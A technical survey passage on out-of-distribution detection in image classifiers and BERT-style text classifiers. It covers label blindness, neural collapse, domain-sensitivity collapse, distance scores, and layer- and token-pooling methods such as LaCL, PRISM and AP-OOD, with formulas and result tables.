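A vector z that determines y₁ must carry at least as many bits as y₁, and z = y₁ reaches this minimum. At the minimum, z therefore holds no information about x beyond y₁, and it is independent of x₂ because y₁ is. Selecting the ID data by label filters on x₂, which leaves the distribution of x₁ unchanged. The vectors of known and withheld classes therefore have the same distribution, so any score computed from them does too, and the AUROC is exactly 50%.

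This conclusion applies only to OOD inputs that differ from the ID data in x₂ but not in x₁. A photograph of a lorry also differs from a photograph of a face in x₁, so z may separate the two perfectly.

The premises rarely hold exactly. A smile changes the shape of a face, and some people in a dataset may smile more than others, so x₁ and x₂ are seldom independent. The fourth premise is also an idealisation. The self-supervised contrastive loss has no term that penalises surplus information, so a network may keep the facial expression even when the task does not need it.

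If the premises hold only roughly, Fano's inequality limits how well any method can predict a label from z. Suppose known and withheld classes are equally common, and z carries I bits about which of the two an input belongs to. The error rate e of any classifier that uses z then satisfies

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I.

With I = 0, the error rate is 50%. With 0.01 bits, it is at least 44%, and with 0.1 bits it is at least 32%, so a tenth of a bit could be enough to classify 68% of inputs correctly. But this limit is for a classifier built with knowledge of the withheld classes. A distance score fitted only to the known classes may use much less of the available information, so it can perform close to chance even in a space that is far from meeting the theorem's conditions.

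### The Adjacent OOD test

The paper looks for label blindness in practice by training on a random three quarters of a dataset's classes and using the rest as OOD data. It repeats this with three random splits. The training classes and OOD classes come from the same source and may share almost everything except the label.

The three main datasets cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes. The labelled baseline is an ordinary classifier scored by its highest class probability. One unlabelled network uses the self-supervised contrastive loss, and another learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated.

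| Training and score (AUROC, %) | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, highest class probability | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| Contrastive without labels, Mahalanobis | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Contrastive without labels, kNN | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 71.1 | 47.9 |

On faces and cars, the networks trained without labels performed close to chance, even though the best training checkpoint was chosen using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs labels. A detector that repaints masked parts of an image and measures how much they change did no better, with AUROCs between 52% and 55% on the three main datasets.

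With the same contrastive training, the kNN score separated faces (ID) from CIFAR-10 photographs (OOD) almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 52.0% for withheld expressions. Testing this detector only on other datasets would not reveal its failure on withheld expressions.

The results on withheld CIFAR classes are milder. Classes such as aeroplane and dog look so different that many training tasks will preserve something that separates them. Label blindness is therefore a risk mainly where classes differ in fine details that the training task can ignore.

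The experiment varies both the labels and the score, since the labelled network uses class probabilities and the unlabelled contrastive and rotation networks use distances. Using the Mahalanobis score for all the networks would better isolate the effect of labels. The labelled baseline is also weak in absolute terms, accepting 88% of the withheld expressions at a threshold set to accept 95% of known ones. Training on labels for happiness and anger preserves the features that separate those two expressions, which may not be the features that distinguish disgust.

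Labels can also enter through pre-training. The paper tested CLIPN, a variant of CLIP that detects OOD images without training on the ID data. With one of its three scoring rules, CLIPN beat the labelled baseline on cars (81.1% AUROC) and food (84.9%), but it reached only 44.2% on faces. The captions in its pre-training data often name car models and dishes, whereas many pictures captioned "angry" contain no face. Detection depends on whether some part of training rewarded telling the classes apart, even if the labels did not come from the developer.

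According to the paper, unlabelled detectors are acceptable where missing a new class does no harm. If a medical system only has to detect that a patient has some disease, it can safely treat a novel disease as a familiar one. Unlabelled detectors are also acceptable where no new classes will be added, as with aircraft of the Second World War.

### Neural collapse

Training on labels loses information through neural collapse, which Kim and Yoon's argument for MahaVar relies on. As the vectors of each class converge to their mean, the C class means, measured from the overall mean, become equal in length and spread out until the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1). The final layer's weights for each class align with that class's mean, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

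Collapse can help detection in the same way as the tighter classes of contrastive training, provided that OOD vectors move towards the class means less than in-distribution vectors do. But it also removes differences within classes, which hurts transfer, the ability to reuse the vectors for new classes. For example, if every photograph of a dog produces the same vector, nobody can use these vectors to train a classifier of breeds.

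Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to obtain both benefits by using different layers. Their network has an encoder, whose vectors serve for transfer, followed by a two-layer projector and a classifier for detection. To keep the encoder from collapsing, they add a loss that pushes each vector away from its closest neighbour in a batch of N inputs:

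L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖z_n − z_i‖.

The vectors have length 1. As two of them approach each other, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity and the loss grows without limit, so the inputs of a class cannot all map to the same point.

The projector should collapse. Harun and colleagues fix its weights before training to the pattern that class means form under full collapse, and scale its output to length 1. For a layer with D outputs, the fixed matrix is

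√(D/(D − 1)) (I − 11ᵀ/D),

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Apart from the scaling factor, it subtracts the average coordinate from every coordinate. The projector is thus a device for arranging vectors, and any compression comes from the reduced variation within classes.

Three networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight OOD sets, using the energy score for detection. Transfer error is the share of images misclassified by a small classifier trained to predict the OOD sets' own classes from a network's vectors.

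| | VGG17 | ResNet-18 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95, ordinary network (%) | 94.9 | 97.4 | 90.2 |
| FPR95, encoder (%) | 87.6 | 86.2 | 90.9 |
| FPR95, projector (%) | 65.1 | 69.7 | 83.2 |
| Transfer error, ordinary network (%) | 49.5 | 49.4 | 52.7 |
| Transfer error, encoder (%) | 41.9 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Transfer error, projector (%) | 66.4 | 63.1 | 63.5 |

The projector was better for detection and the encoder was better for transfer in all three networks. With VGG17, a projector with trainable weights had an FPR95 of 74.0%, so fixing the weights helped.

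Collapse alone does not explain these results. Harun and colleagues measure the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a lower value means stronger collapse. On ViT-Tiny, their method collapsed classes less than the ordinary network did (2.75 against 2.47), yet detection improved. On VGG17, a one-layer projector collapsed them slightly more than the two-layer version (0.375 against 0.393) but had an FPR95 of 87.4%. The two convolutional networks also started from a baseline no better than guessing, so they had a lot of room to improve. The study uses the energy score, so it does not show how much collapse would help Mahalanobis or kNN.

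### Domain-Sensitivity Collapse

The French request in the opening example has an equivalent in image classifiers trained on a single domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (*Beyond the Class Subspace*, 2026) argue that training on labels makes such a classifier insensitive to a change of domain, an effect they call Domain-Sensitivity Collapse.

In a linear model of this mechanism, let x = y a + s, where y is 1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the two classes, and s is variation unrelated to the class. The network computes z = Ax and predicts y from z. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large entries in A. Making A sensitive to directions perpendicular to a raises the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best A maps those directions to zero. A domain shift δ perpendicular to a therefore leaves z unchanged,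 because Aδ = 0.

In a deep network, the suppression is usually incomplete. Yang and colleagues divide the activation space into a class subspace, which contains most of the ID variance, and the directions perpendicular to it. Suppose OOD vectors match ID vectors to within ε inside the class subspace, and the perpendicular components of both have a root-mean-square length of at most τ. The kNN distances of the two groups then differ by at most roughly ε + 2τ. The paper prints the second term as 4τ², but its proof begins by comparing unsquared distances, which can differ by an amount of order τ.

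A small difference in distance may still be easy to detect, because AUROC depends only on ranking. If ID vectors had length 0.001 outside the class subspace and OOD vectors had length 0.01, that length alone would separate them perfectly. The Mahalanobis score can use such differences unless shrinkage reduces the weight of those directions too much. Yang and colleagues found some evidence that a weakened signal remained after collapse in their own networks. Outside the class subspace, OOD vectors were on average longer than ID vectors in 38 of 40 training splits.

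To measure collapse, the paper uses effective rank. If p_j is the share of the ID variance along principal direction j, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ_j p_j ln p_j).

The effective rank equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. On six of eight datasets, the effective rank of a ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional activations was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. For example, it was 8.1 for a satellite dataset with seven training classes. The two exceptions were datasets of rock and rubbish photographs, which vary greatly within each class. The activations for the rock photographs had an effective rank of 308, although there were only five classes.

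Detection sometimes remained good despite severe collapse. The paper reports the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ID inputs a detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. The clothing, colon tissue and food datasets had all collapsed to about one dimension per class. With the Mahalanobis score and OOD images from other domains, the false-alarm rate was 6% for clothing, 13% for colon tissue and 52% for food. Effective rank measures how evenly the ID data spread, but the false-alarm rate also depends on where the OOD images land.

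### Restoring what the labels discard

Yang and colleagues use the general image network DINOv2 as a teacher to preserve sensitivity to the domain. Their method, Teacher-Guided Training, has four steps.

1. Pass each ID training image through the frozen teacher and subtract the average of the teacher's vectors.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means. What remains describes variation within classes, such as lighting or style.
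3. Train the classifier on the class labels, and train a small auxiliary network to predict the remainder from the classifier's activation. The additional loss is 1 minus the cosine between the prediction and the remainder.
4. Discard the teacher and the auxiliary network, and compute any OOD score from the classifier alone.

For each of the eight datasets, about a third of the classes served as in-domain OOD data, and images such as digits, textures, scenes and chest X-rays served as out-of-domain data. The table gives average false-alarm rates at 95% detection.

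| Training and score (false-alarm rate, %) | Other domains | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels, Mahalanobis | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| Class labels with teacher, Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 59.1 |
| Supervised contrastive, Mahalanobis | 32.0 | 80.8 |
| Class labels, kNN | 35.0 | 70.3 |
| Class labels with teacher, kNN | 22.7 | 68.4 |
| Supervised contrastive, kNN | 44.4 | 64.7 |
| Frozen teacher alone, Mahalanobis | 1.1 | 81.2 |

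The frozen teacher's results are close to those in the language-only row of the opening example. It detected images from other domains almost perfectly but was poor at finding withheld classes. For colon tissue, it had to flag every familiar image to catch 95% of the withheld types. The classifier trained on labels did better on withheld classes but much worse on other domains.

Adding the teacher to training improved both, though a false-alarm rate of 59% on withheld classes is still too high for most uses. Supervised contrastive training was not an adequate substitute, because it made detection of other domains worse with both scores and improved detection of withheld classes only with kNN. This agrees with the linear model, since pulling the members of a class together does not train the network to preserve what all the classes share.

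Yang and colleagues discard the teacher so that it doesn't have to run after deployment. A developer who could run both models might instead keep the teacher as a separate detector for inputs from other domains, which it detected far better than the classifier it had helped to train. The developer would still need the classifier to detect new classes, and would have to control the combined false alarms of the two detectors.

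The benefit was smaller when the classifier itself started from DINOv2. With the Mahalanobis score, the false-alarm rate fell from 22.3% to 21.5% for other domains and from 68.3% to 64.2% for withheld classes. The teacher probably added little because its activations and the student's were similar from the start.

The weight of the additional loss also matters. On the satellite dataset, raising it from 0.5 to 2 increased the Mahalanobis false-alarm rate on withheld classes from 37.5% to 48.7%. Other scores did best at intermediate weights. The effect on classification accuracy also varied, from a gain of 7.7 points on rocks to a loss of 4.1 points on yoga poses.

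### Unusual features and unusual sources

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to using a classifier's activations for OOD detection at all. They argue that a distance score measures whether an input has unusual features, while the goal of OOD detection is to determine whether the input comes from an unusual source. A better score cannot tell the sources apart if the network never learned the features that distinguish them.

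They demonstrate the problem with a small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which classified 95% of test images correctly. When they presented dogs as OOD inputs, the dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. The network needed only features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs share most of those features.

To test whether larger networks retain the necessary information, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD activations and tested it on new ones. No real detector has access to such training data. With ImageNet as ID data and images from other classes as near-OOD data, the classifier's error (100% minus the AUROC) was more than 5% even on activations from the largest DINOv2 network.

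The paper's description of this error as irreducible is too strong. A distance score can separate a point at the centre of a ring from the points on the ring, even though a linear classifier can't. But the experiment does show that information about new classes is hard to extract, even with labelled OOD examples.

Li and colleagues applied PCA to ID and OOD activations together and kept the number of components, from 32 to 256, that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 points across four ImageNet networks. On one of these networks, a small vision transformer, the 32 components that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A short vector can therefore work much better than the full activation, but the right components depend on OOD data that the developer does not have.

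The dependence remains even when the ID distribution is known exactly. Suppose ID inputs are single numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. By Bayes' rule, the best way to rank the inputs is by the ratio of their densities under the two sources. Here its logarithm is

log [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] = 2x − 2,

so the best score is simply x, with an AUROC of 92.1%. The distance from the ID mean, |x|, reaches 85.5%. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, |x| would still reach 85.5%, but x would fall to 7.9%. The distance score is a compromise that works moderately well in both directions, and with only ID data there is no basis for preferring one of them.

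A more accurate description of the ID data can make detection worse. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues gradually shrank the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score toward the identity matrix. As they did, the Gaussian model fitted the ID activations less well but detected OOD images better. Choosing the amount of shrinkage by the model's fit to ID validation data would therefore have led to worse detection in this case.

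### Which shifts matter to the task

A developer can reply that a classifier can often handle inputs from a new source. Zhou and colleagues take this view and count only semantic shift as OOD. In a space that keeps only the topic, the French request about a lost card has the same vector as an English one, so the classifier gives both the same correct answer.

Li and colleagues accept part of this argument. They would rather have a medical system handle images from a new hospital correctly than just flag them as different, and they warn that training for detection can interfere with correct handling. When they trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10% across their tests.

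The reply does not cover new classes. The dog also shares its vector with a familiar class, so the classifier wrongly answers "cat". Equal vectors guarantee equal answers, but those answers are correct only if the input belongs to a known class. The reply also holds only if the classifier's answer is all that matters. For example, the bank needs to detect the language of a French request if its assistant can identify the topic but can reply only in English.

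The objection is therefore most serious for near-OOD inputs, where a classifier may lack the feature that marks a new class. It is weaker for changes of source that leave the correct answer and the classifier's output unchanged. Distance scores may still be useful, since they only need to work on the OOD inputs the classifier actually receives. But success on one set of OOD inputs is poor evidence that the scores will work on another set that differs in other features.

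### Choosing the training signal

For the bank, these results suggest different strengths and weaknesses for each way of learning the space.

| Training signal | OOD requests it is likely to catch | OOD requests it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Topic labels | New topics that differ in the features used to separate known topics | Other languages; new topics that resemble a known one |
| No labels | Requests that differ in features the training task needs | New topics, if the task can be solved without the topic |
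| Frozen general network | Requests from clearly different sources | New topics within banking |
| Topic labels and a general teacher | More requests from other sources than with labels alone | Many new topics close to known ones |
| Topic labels and an "unknown" class | Requests similar to the examples of that class | Requests closer to a known topic than to those examples |

Another test by Li and colleagues supports the last row. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unknown" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

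More detailed labels can help detect requests on new topics. If the bank labels lost and stolen cards separately, the network has to keep features that it could discard with a single "cards" label, and some of them may reveal a new kind of card request. But adding a language label would not help while every ID request is in English, because the network could predict the label without using the request. To preserve a feature that never varies in the ID data, the bank would need text from elsewhere or a network already trained on such text.

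## Combining layers and tokens into one compact vector

Earlier layers may hold information that the penultimate layer no longer contains, and averaging over tokens also loses information. Keeping every layer's output for every token is impractical, since BERT-base's 12 layers produce 9,216 numbers per token. Several methods therefore compress many layers, or many tokens, into one short vector.

### The best layer depends on the OOD data

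Cho and colleagues measured the AUROC of each BERT layer. The upper layers tended to do better than the lower ones, but the last layer was not always the best. Earlier BERT studies they cite found grammatical information mainly in the middle layers and information about meaning in all layers. A request that combines familiar words in an unfamiliar way might therefore stand out more in a middle layer than in the last one.

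Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector for images can compute a score at several layers and learn a weight for each from OOD examples. More recently, Krumpl and colleagues refitted these weights with different OOD sets and found that the weights depended on the set used. With some OOD sets for microscope images of tissue, most of the weight went to the early layers. The middle layers got more weight with sets for surgical video, and the later layers with sets for ImageNet. Even for ImageNet, two sets of near-OOD images led to different weights.

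A plausible reason is that a slide from another laboratory differs in colour and texture, which early layers represent, while a new kind of animal differs in features that only later layers compute. A developer cannot determine which layer to use from ID data alone. Learning the weights from OOD examples does not always work either. The weighted detector averaged an AUROC of 98.4% on the medical benchmarks but 54.4% on ImageNet, close to chance.

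### Why adding up layer scores can fail

An alternative is to compute an OOD score at every layer and add the scores. This works well if each layer contributes some evidence and the layers make different errors. Suppose that OOD inputs score one standard deviation higher than ID inputs on average at each of 12 layers, and that the noise is independent across layers. The AUROC is then 76% for a single layer and 99% for the sum.

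But if one layer separates the groups by three standard deviations and the other 11 carry no information, that layer alone has an AUROC of 98%, while the sum of all 12 has only 73%. The useless layers add noise to the sum, just as irrelevant dimensions add noise to a distance. Real layers fall between these cases, and their errors are correlated because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below.

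Cho and colleagues compared the last layer with the sum over all layers, using BERT fine-tuned with cross-entropy.

| ID data and OOD data (FPR95, %) | Cosine: last layer | Cosine: sum | Mahalanobis: last layer | Mahalanobis: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larson requests, SNIPS | 27.1 | 11.5 | 20.3 | 11.5 |
| Larson requests, Banking77 | 13.1 | 10.7 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| Larson requests, Larson out-of-scope requests | 12.1 | 10.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
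| Larson requests, withheld intents | 39.0 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 40.1 |
| Banking77, withheld intents | 55.6 | 52.5 | 56.2 | 60.5 |

Compared with the last layer, the sum helped in all three far-OOD tests, most of all on SNIPS. With withheld intents, it slightly improved the cosine score but not the Mahalanobis score. The rise from 56.2% to 60.5% is within the variation between runs, but AUROC also fell, from 88.6% to 87.2%. The sum often did worse than the best single layer in the near-OOD tests, probably because the lower layers add little when known and withheld intents share so much vocabulary.

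Cho and colleagues suggest that Mahalanobis scores are harder to add because they have no upper limit, whereas a cosine lies between −1 and 1. A layer with large distances can dominate the total. The version they tested squeezes the values of every layer except the last to between −1 and 1 before measuring distances, but this evidently did not solve the problem.

A sum of separate scores also ignores how the layers vary together. Suppose two layers each produce one number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 on ID data. An input with the values 1 and −1 is unremarkable at each layer, and its two Mahalanobis scores add up to 2. But ID inputs almost never have a high value at one layer and a low value at the other. Under the full covariance matrix, the variance in that direction is only 0.1, so the joint Mahalanobis score is 2/0.1 = 20. The separate scores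 for the values 1 and 1 also add up to 2, but their joint score is only about 1.1. To use such relationships, a detector has to combine the layers before it computes the score.

### LaCL

LaCL, short for layer-agnostic contrastive learning, is the method that Cho and colleagues propose for doing so. It retrains BERT together with a small compression network:

1. BERT processes a request, and LaCL averages the token activations of each layer. This gives 12 vectors of 768 numbers.
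2. A two-layer neural network, shared by all the layers, maps each vector first to 1,024 numbers and then to 64.
3. LaCL joins the 12 short vectors end to end into a vector *z* of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers.
4. Training applies the supervised contrastive loss to *z*, together with a penalty on neighbouring layers whose short vectors are too similar.
5. At test time, LaCL finds the training request whose *z* has the highest cosine similarity to that of the new request. The lower this similarity, the more likely the request is OOD. If the similarity is high enough, the assistant uses the intent of the training request.

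LaCL compresses 9,216 pooled numbers to 768, as many as a single BERT layer has. It therefore needs as much storage per request as a detector that reads only the last layer, but its vector draws on every layer, and one search through the stored requests replaces 12. The shared network is small, with about 850,000 parameters.

The penalty compares each coordinate at one layer with the same coordinate at the next. For coordinate d and a batch of requests b, let c_bd be its value at one layer and c′_bd its value at the next. Their similarity is

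r_d = Σ_b c_bd c′_bd / √(Σ_b c_bd² × Σ_b c′_bd²).

LaCL sums every r_d that is at least 0.5, over all 11 pairs of neighbouring layers, and adds the total to the loss as a penalty. Suppose a coordinate has the values 1, 2 and 2 for three requests at one layer. If its values for the same requests at the next layer are 2, 2 and 1, then r_d = 8/9, which is included in the penalty. If they are 2, 1 and −2, then r_d = 0, which is not included.

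The penalty is meant to make the layers contribute different information, but it only loosely enforces this. Values of −1, −2 and −2 at the next layer would give r_d = −1 and incur no penalty, although they repeat the first layer's information with the sign reversed. The penalty also doesn't detect repeated information that has moved from one coordinate to another.

When the layer vectors are joined, a new request must resemble a single stored request across all layers to count as a close match. Suppose it resembles stored request A in the lower half of the layers (cosine 0.9) but not in the upper half (0.1), and resembles stored request B in the opposite way. Searching for the nearest example separately at each layer gives an average similarity of 0.9. If the vectors are joined and each layer's vector has the same norm, the highest similarity is 0.5. Joining therefore makes it easier to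 detect an OOD request that combines the phrasing of one known request with the topic of another.

### How much the layers contribute

On Banking77 with half the intents withheld, Cho and colleagues added the parts of LaCL one at a time.

| Training (cosine score) | AUROC, % | FPR95, % |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.53 | 55.39 |
| Adding the supervised contrastive loss | 91.68 | 39.55 |
| Adding the compression of all layers | 92.23 | 37.62 |
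| Adding the penalty on similar layers (LaCL) | 92.84 | 35.13 |
| LaCL, scoring only the upper half of the layers | 92.51 | 37.34 |
| LaCL, training and scoring only the upper half | 92.55 | 38.71 |

FPR95 falls by 20.3 points in total. The contrastive loss accounts for 15.8 of these, compressing all layers for 1.9, and the penalty for 2.5. The two smaller reductions are about as large as the variation between runs for several methods in the paper's main results, so their individual contributions are uncertain, though together they probably help. The last two rows also suggest that the lower layers contain some useful evidence, even though they detect OOD requests poorly by themselves. Dropping them at test time roughly halves the length of *z* but raises FPR95 by 2.2 points.

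In the main results, averaged over five runs, LaCL had an FPR95 of 35.7% on the same task. The best competing method, which used contrastive training and summed cosine scores over layers, had 42.9%. On withheld Larson intents, LaCL had 26.6%, compared with 30.5% for the best alternative. When Cho and colleagues scored each layer of the LaCL-trained network separately and added the scores, FPR95 on Banking77 rose to 42.7%.

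The choice of score matters as much as the choice of layers. Replacing cosine with the Mahalanobis score raised LaCL's FPR95 on Banking77 from 35.7% to 47.7%. Cho and colleagues attribute the increase to the Mahalanobis score's Gaussian assumption, which they argue holds for networks trained with cross-entropy. LaCL does not use that loss.

This explanation is incomplete. The loss is the same for every dataset, yet the two scores differed by only 1.4 points on withheld Larson intents. Sehwag and colleagues also got good results from the Mahalanobis score with image networks trained without cross-entropy. On Banking77, the Mahalanobis result had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across runs, compared with 0.6 for cosine, which could mean that the covariance estimate was unstable. If so, shrinkage might have narrowed the gap.

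LaCL's remaining errors often involve a single misleading word. It accepted a question about renting skis as a request for a rental car, and a question about the best oil for cooking chicken as one about changing engine oil. Combining the layers evidently did not stop the network from relying on keywords. LaCL also handled typing errors and slang poorly.

These results are from 2022 and use BERT, which is far smaller than current language models. LaCL also changes all of BERT's weights during training. The size of each short vector depends on the network. In a model with 24 layers of 1,024 numbers, giving *z* the length of one layer would require short vectors of 42.7 numbers, so a developer would have to choose a new size and test it.

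### PRISM

PRISM, the method of Krumpl and colleagues from September 2026, combines layers without retraining the network. It is a method for image classifiers and works as follows:

1. Read the outputs of several layers spread evenly through the network. In a ResNet-50 these are the outputs of its four stages.
2. Average each output over the positions in the image, divide the resulting vector by its length, and join the vectors end to end. For a ResNet-50, this gives 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,840 numbers.
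3. Fit PCA to the joined vectors of ID images and keep 512 components.
4. Compute the class-wise Mahalanobis distance within those components, and multiply it by the squared length of the residual.

Only the class means require labels. Because the covariance matrix covers the components of the joined vector, the distance can detect an unusual combination of values at different layers, as in the two-layer example above. Dividing each layer's vector by its length keeps the layers with the largest activations from dominating PCA. Without this step, the average FPR95 rose from 23.7% to 36.8%.

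The paper's other comparisons let readers separate the benefit of joining the layers from the benefit of compressing them. The averages cover ImageNet, three medical tasks and four industrial tasks.

| Detector | AUROC, % | FPR95, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ on the penultimate layer | 88.4 | 39.4 |
| Mahalanobis++ at each layer, scores averaged | 90.1 | 32.1 |
| Mahalanobis on the joined vector, without PCA | 92.8 | 24.8 |
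| PRISM | 93.5 | 23.7 |

Averaging the scores of separate layers helped, but joining their vectors before scoring helped more. Most of PRISM's advantage was present before any compression. PCA and the residual together lowered FPR95 by only another 1.2 points, so PCA is useful here mainly because it makes the covariance matrix smaller. Changing the number of components from 512 had little effect on FPR95, which was 25.8% with 128 components and 25.1% with 768.

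### Multiplying the distance and the residual

Multiplying the Mahalanobis distance by the squared residual requires no constant to balance them, because doubling every squared residual would double every score and leave the ranking unchanged. Adding them would require scaling them first, since the distance might be in the hundreds while the squared residual is below 1.

The drawback is that a product is small whenever either factor is near zero. Suppose each factor is divided by its average over ID images, so that a typical ID image scores 1 × 1 = 1. An image with three times the usual value of both factors scores 9. But an image with eight times the usual distance inside the subspace and a tenth of the usual residual scores only 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, which makes it seem slightly more familiar than the typical image. With a sum, it would score 8.1, compared with 2 for the typical image.

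Such cancellation should be rare for a ResNet-50, because the residual combines small deviations in more than 3,000 directions, and these are unlikely to all vanish together. Krumpl and colleagues' ablation reports the factors' average performance (AUROC / FPR95, %).

| Score | ImageNet | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the subspace | 89.9 / 38.6 | 91.4 / 32.3 | 95.2 / 16.1 | 92.2 / 29.0 |
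| Squared residual | 76.4 / 58.2 | 95.7 / 17.2 | 93.8 / 20.3 | 88.6 / 31.9 |
| Product | 89.9 / 35.8 | 94.9 / 21.1 | 95.7 / 14.0 | 93.5 / 23.7 |

On the medical tasks, the residual alone was better than the product. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a weak factor adds noise to the product just as a weak layer adds noise to a sum of layer scores. On average, the product was still better than either factor. It was also slightly better than a sum of the two after scaling, which had an AUROC of 93.2% and an FPR95 of 24.2%, but the difference is too small to settle which rule is better. The averages also don't show how often a near-zero factor hides an OOD image, so a developer who uses the product could monitor each factor separately.

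### PRISM's results by type of OOD input

In the main comparison, which adds the two CIFAR datasets, PRISM had an average AUROC of 93.9% over natural, medical and industrial images. The best of the 22 other detectors, Mahalanobis++, averaged 89.1%. Most of the lead came from the medical images, where PRISM reached 94.9% and Mahalanobis++ 84.1%. On surgical video, PRISM reached 92.6% and Mahalanobis++ 71.7%, while kNN on the penultimate layer was no better than guessing. On industrial images, PRISM and Mahalanobis++ were almost equal (96.6% and 96.1%).

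With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, PRISM had an average AUROC of 90.0%, compared with 89.9% for Mahalanobis++, but the two detectors did well on different datasets. PRISM was weak on near-OOD images, which the overall average doesn't show.

| OOD images for ImageNet (FPR95, %) | Mahalanobis++ | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near-OOD) | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| NINCO (near-OOD) | 60.2 | 70.3 |
| iNaturalist | 48.8 | 36.3 |
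| Textures | 23.4 | 9.4 |
| OpenImage-O | 54.0 | 43.1 |
| Clothing in greyscale (Fashion-MNIST) | 32.4 | 0.0 |

Krumpl and colleagues point out that many images in SSB-Hard show ImageNet objects, such as a picture of a pizza labeled "black olives". That cannot explain the result on NINCO, whose creators removed such images. The same weakness appeared on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, where PRISM's AUROC was 70.6%, compared with 78.5% for the highest class probability. New classes in a familiar style differ from the training classes mainly in features that the later layers compute, so giving the early layers an equal share of the vector dilutes the evidence.

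PRISM is therefore a sensible default when the type of OOD input is unknown and may involve a change of style or equipment, but it is a poor choice for finding new classes among similar photographs. It added less than 1% to the running time of an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on batches of 16 or more images. For ImageNet, its matrices and class means occupy about 11 MB at 32 bits per number, and it stores no training images.

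### When averaging tokens erases the difference

Before combining layers, LaCL averages over the tokens of a text, and PRISM averages over the positions in an image. Averaging dilutes unusual tokens and can also remove a difference that affects every token. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In every ID text, the tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In every OOD text, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0), so no score computed from the averages can separate them.

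Their method replaces the average with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. Like the Mahalanobis score, AP-OOD adds up squared deviations along different directions, but it learns the directions and pools the tokens separately for each one. For direction w_j and a text with token activations h_t, the pooled value is

s_j = Σ_t p_t (w_j·h_t), with p_t = exp(β w_j·h_t) / Σ_u exp(β w_j·h_u).

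A token with a large value along w_j thus receives a large weight p_t. The constant β controls how unequal the weights are, and β = 0 gives the ordinary average. AP-OOD computes a reference value m_j in the same way from the tokens of all ID texts together. The OOD score is

Σ_j (s_j − m_j)².

If w = (1, 1) and β = 1 in the example, the tokens of an ID text have the values 2 and −2 along w, with weights 0.98 and 0.02. Their pooled value is 1.93, which is also the reference value, so an ID text scores 0. The tokens of an OOD text both have the value 0, so its pooled value is 0 and its score is 1.93² = 3.7.

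Training uses ID texts without labels and leaves the language model unchanged. It minimises the average OOD score minus Σ_j ln ‖w_j‖². The logarithmic term prevents the trivial solution of setting every w_j to zero, which would make all the scores zero. Training favours long vectors along which the pooled values of ID texts vary little.

The pooled values s_j form a compressed vector, and the score is the squared Euclidean distance from this vector to the reference values. An article of 500 tokens with 1,024 numbers each has 512,000 numbers, which AP-OOD can reduce to 256. To do this, it uses an extension that gives each pooled value several vectors w_j instead of one. In a test on news summaries, 256 pooled values with four vectors each gave a lower FPR95 (4.0%) than 1,024 pooled values with one vector each (5.7%), with the same number of learned parameters.

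### AP-OOD on summaries and translations

Hofmann and colleagues first tested a summarisation model that others had fine-tuned on XSUM, a collection of BBC news articles. The OOD inputs were Reddit posts, chat dialogues and articles from other news outlets. Three baselines used the average of the token activations. One of them, Deep SVDD, trains a small network to map ID vectors as close as possible to a single point.

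| Detector (FPR95, %) | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Dialogues | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN on averages | 99.4 | 88.5 | 51.3 | 3.1 | 60.6 |
| Mahalanobis on averages | 92.2 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 39.7 |
| Deep SVDD on averages | 74.2 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 27.8 |
| AP-OOD | 12.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

Mahalanobis distance on the averages detected Reddit posts and dialogues easily, so AP-OOD had little to improve there. Its advantage is in distinguishing BBC articles from other news. The ID and OOD texts in that task share a genre, but differences in house style and formatting may make it easier than detecting an unfamiliar topic.

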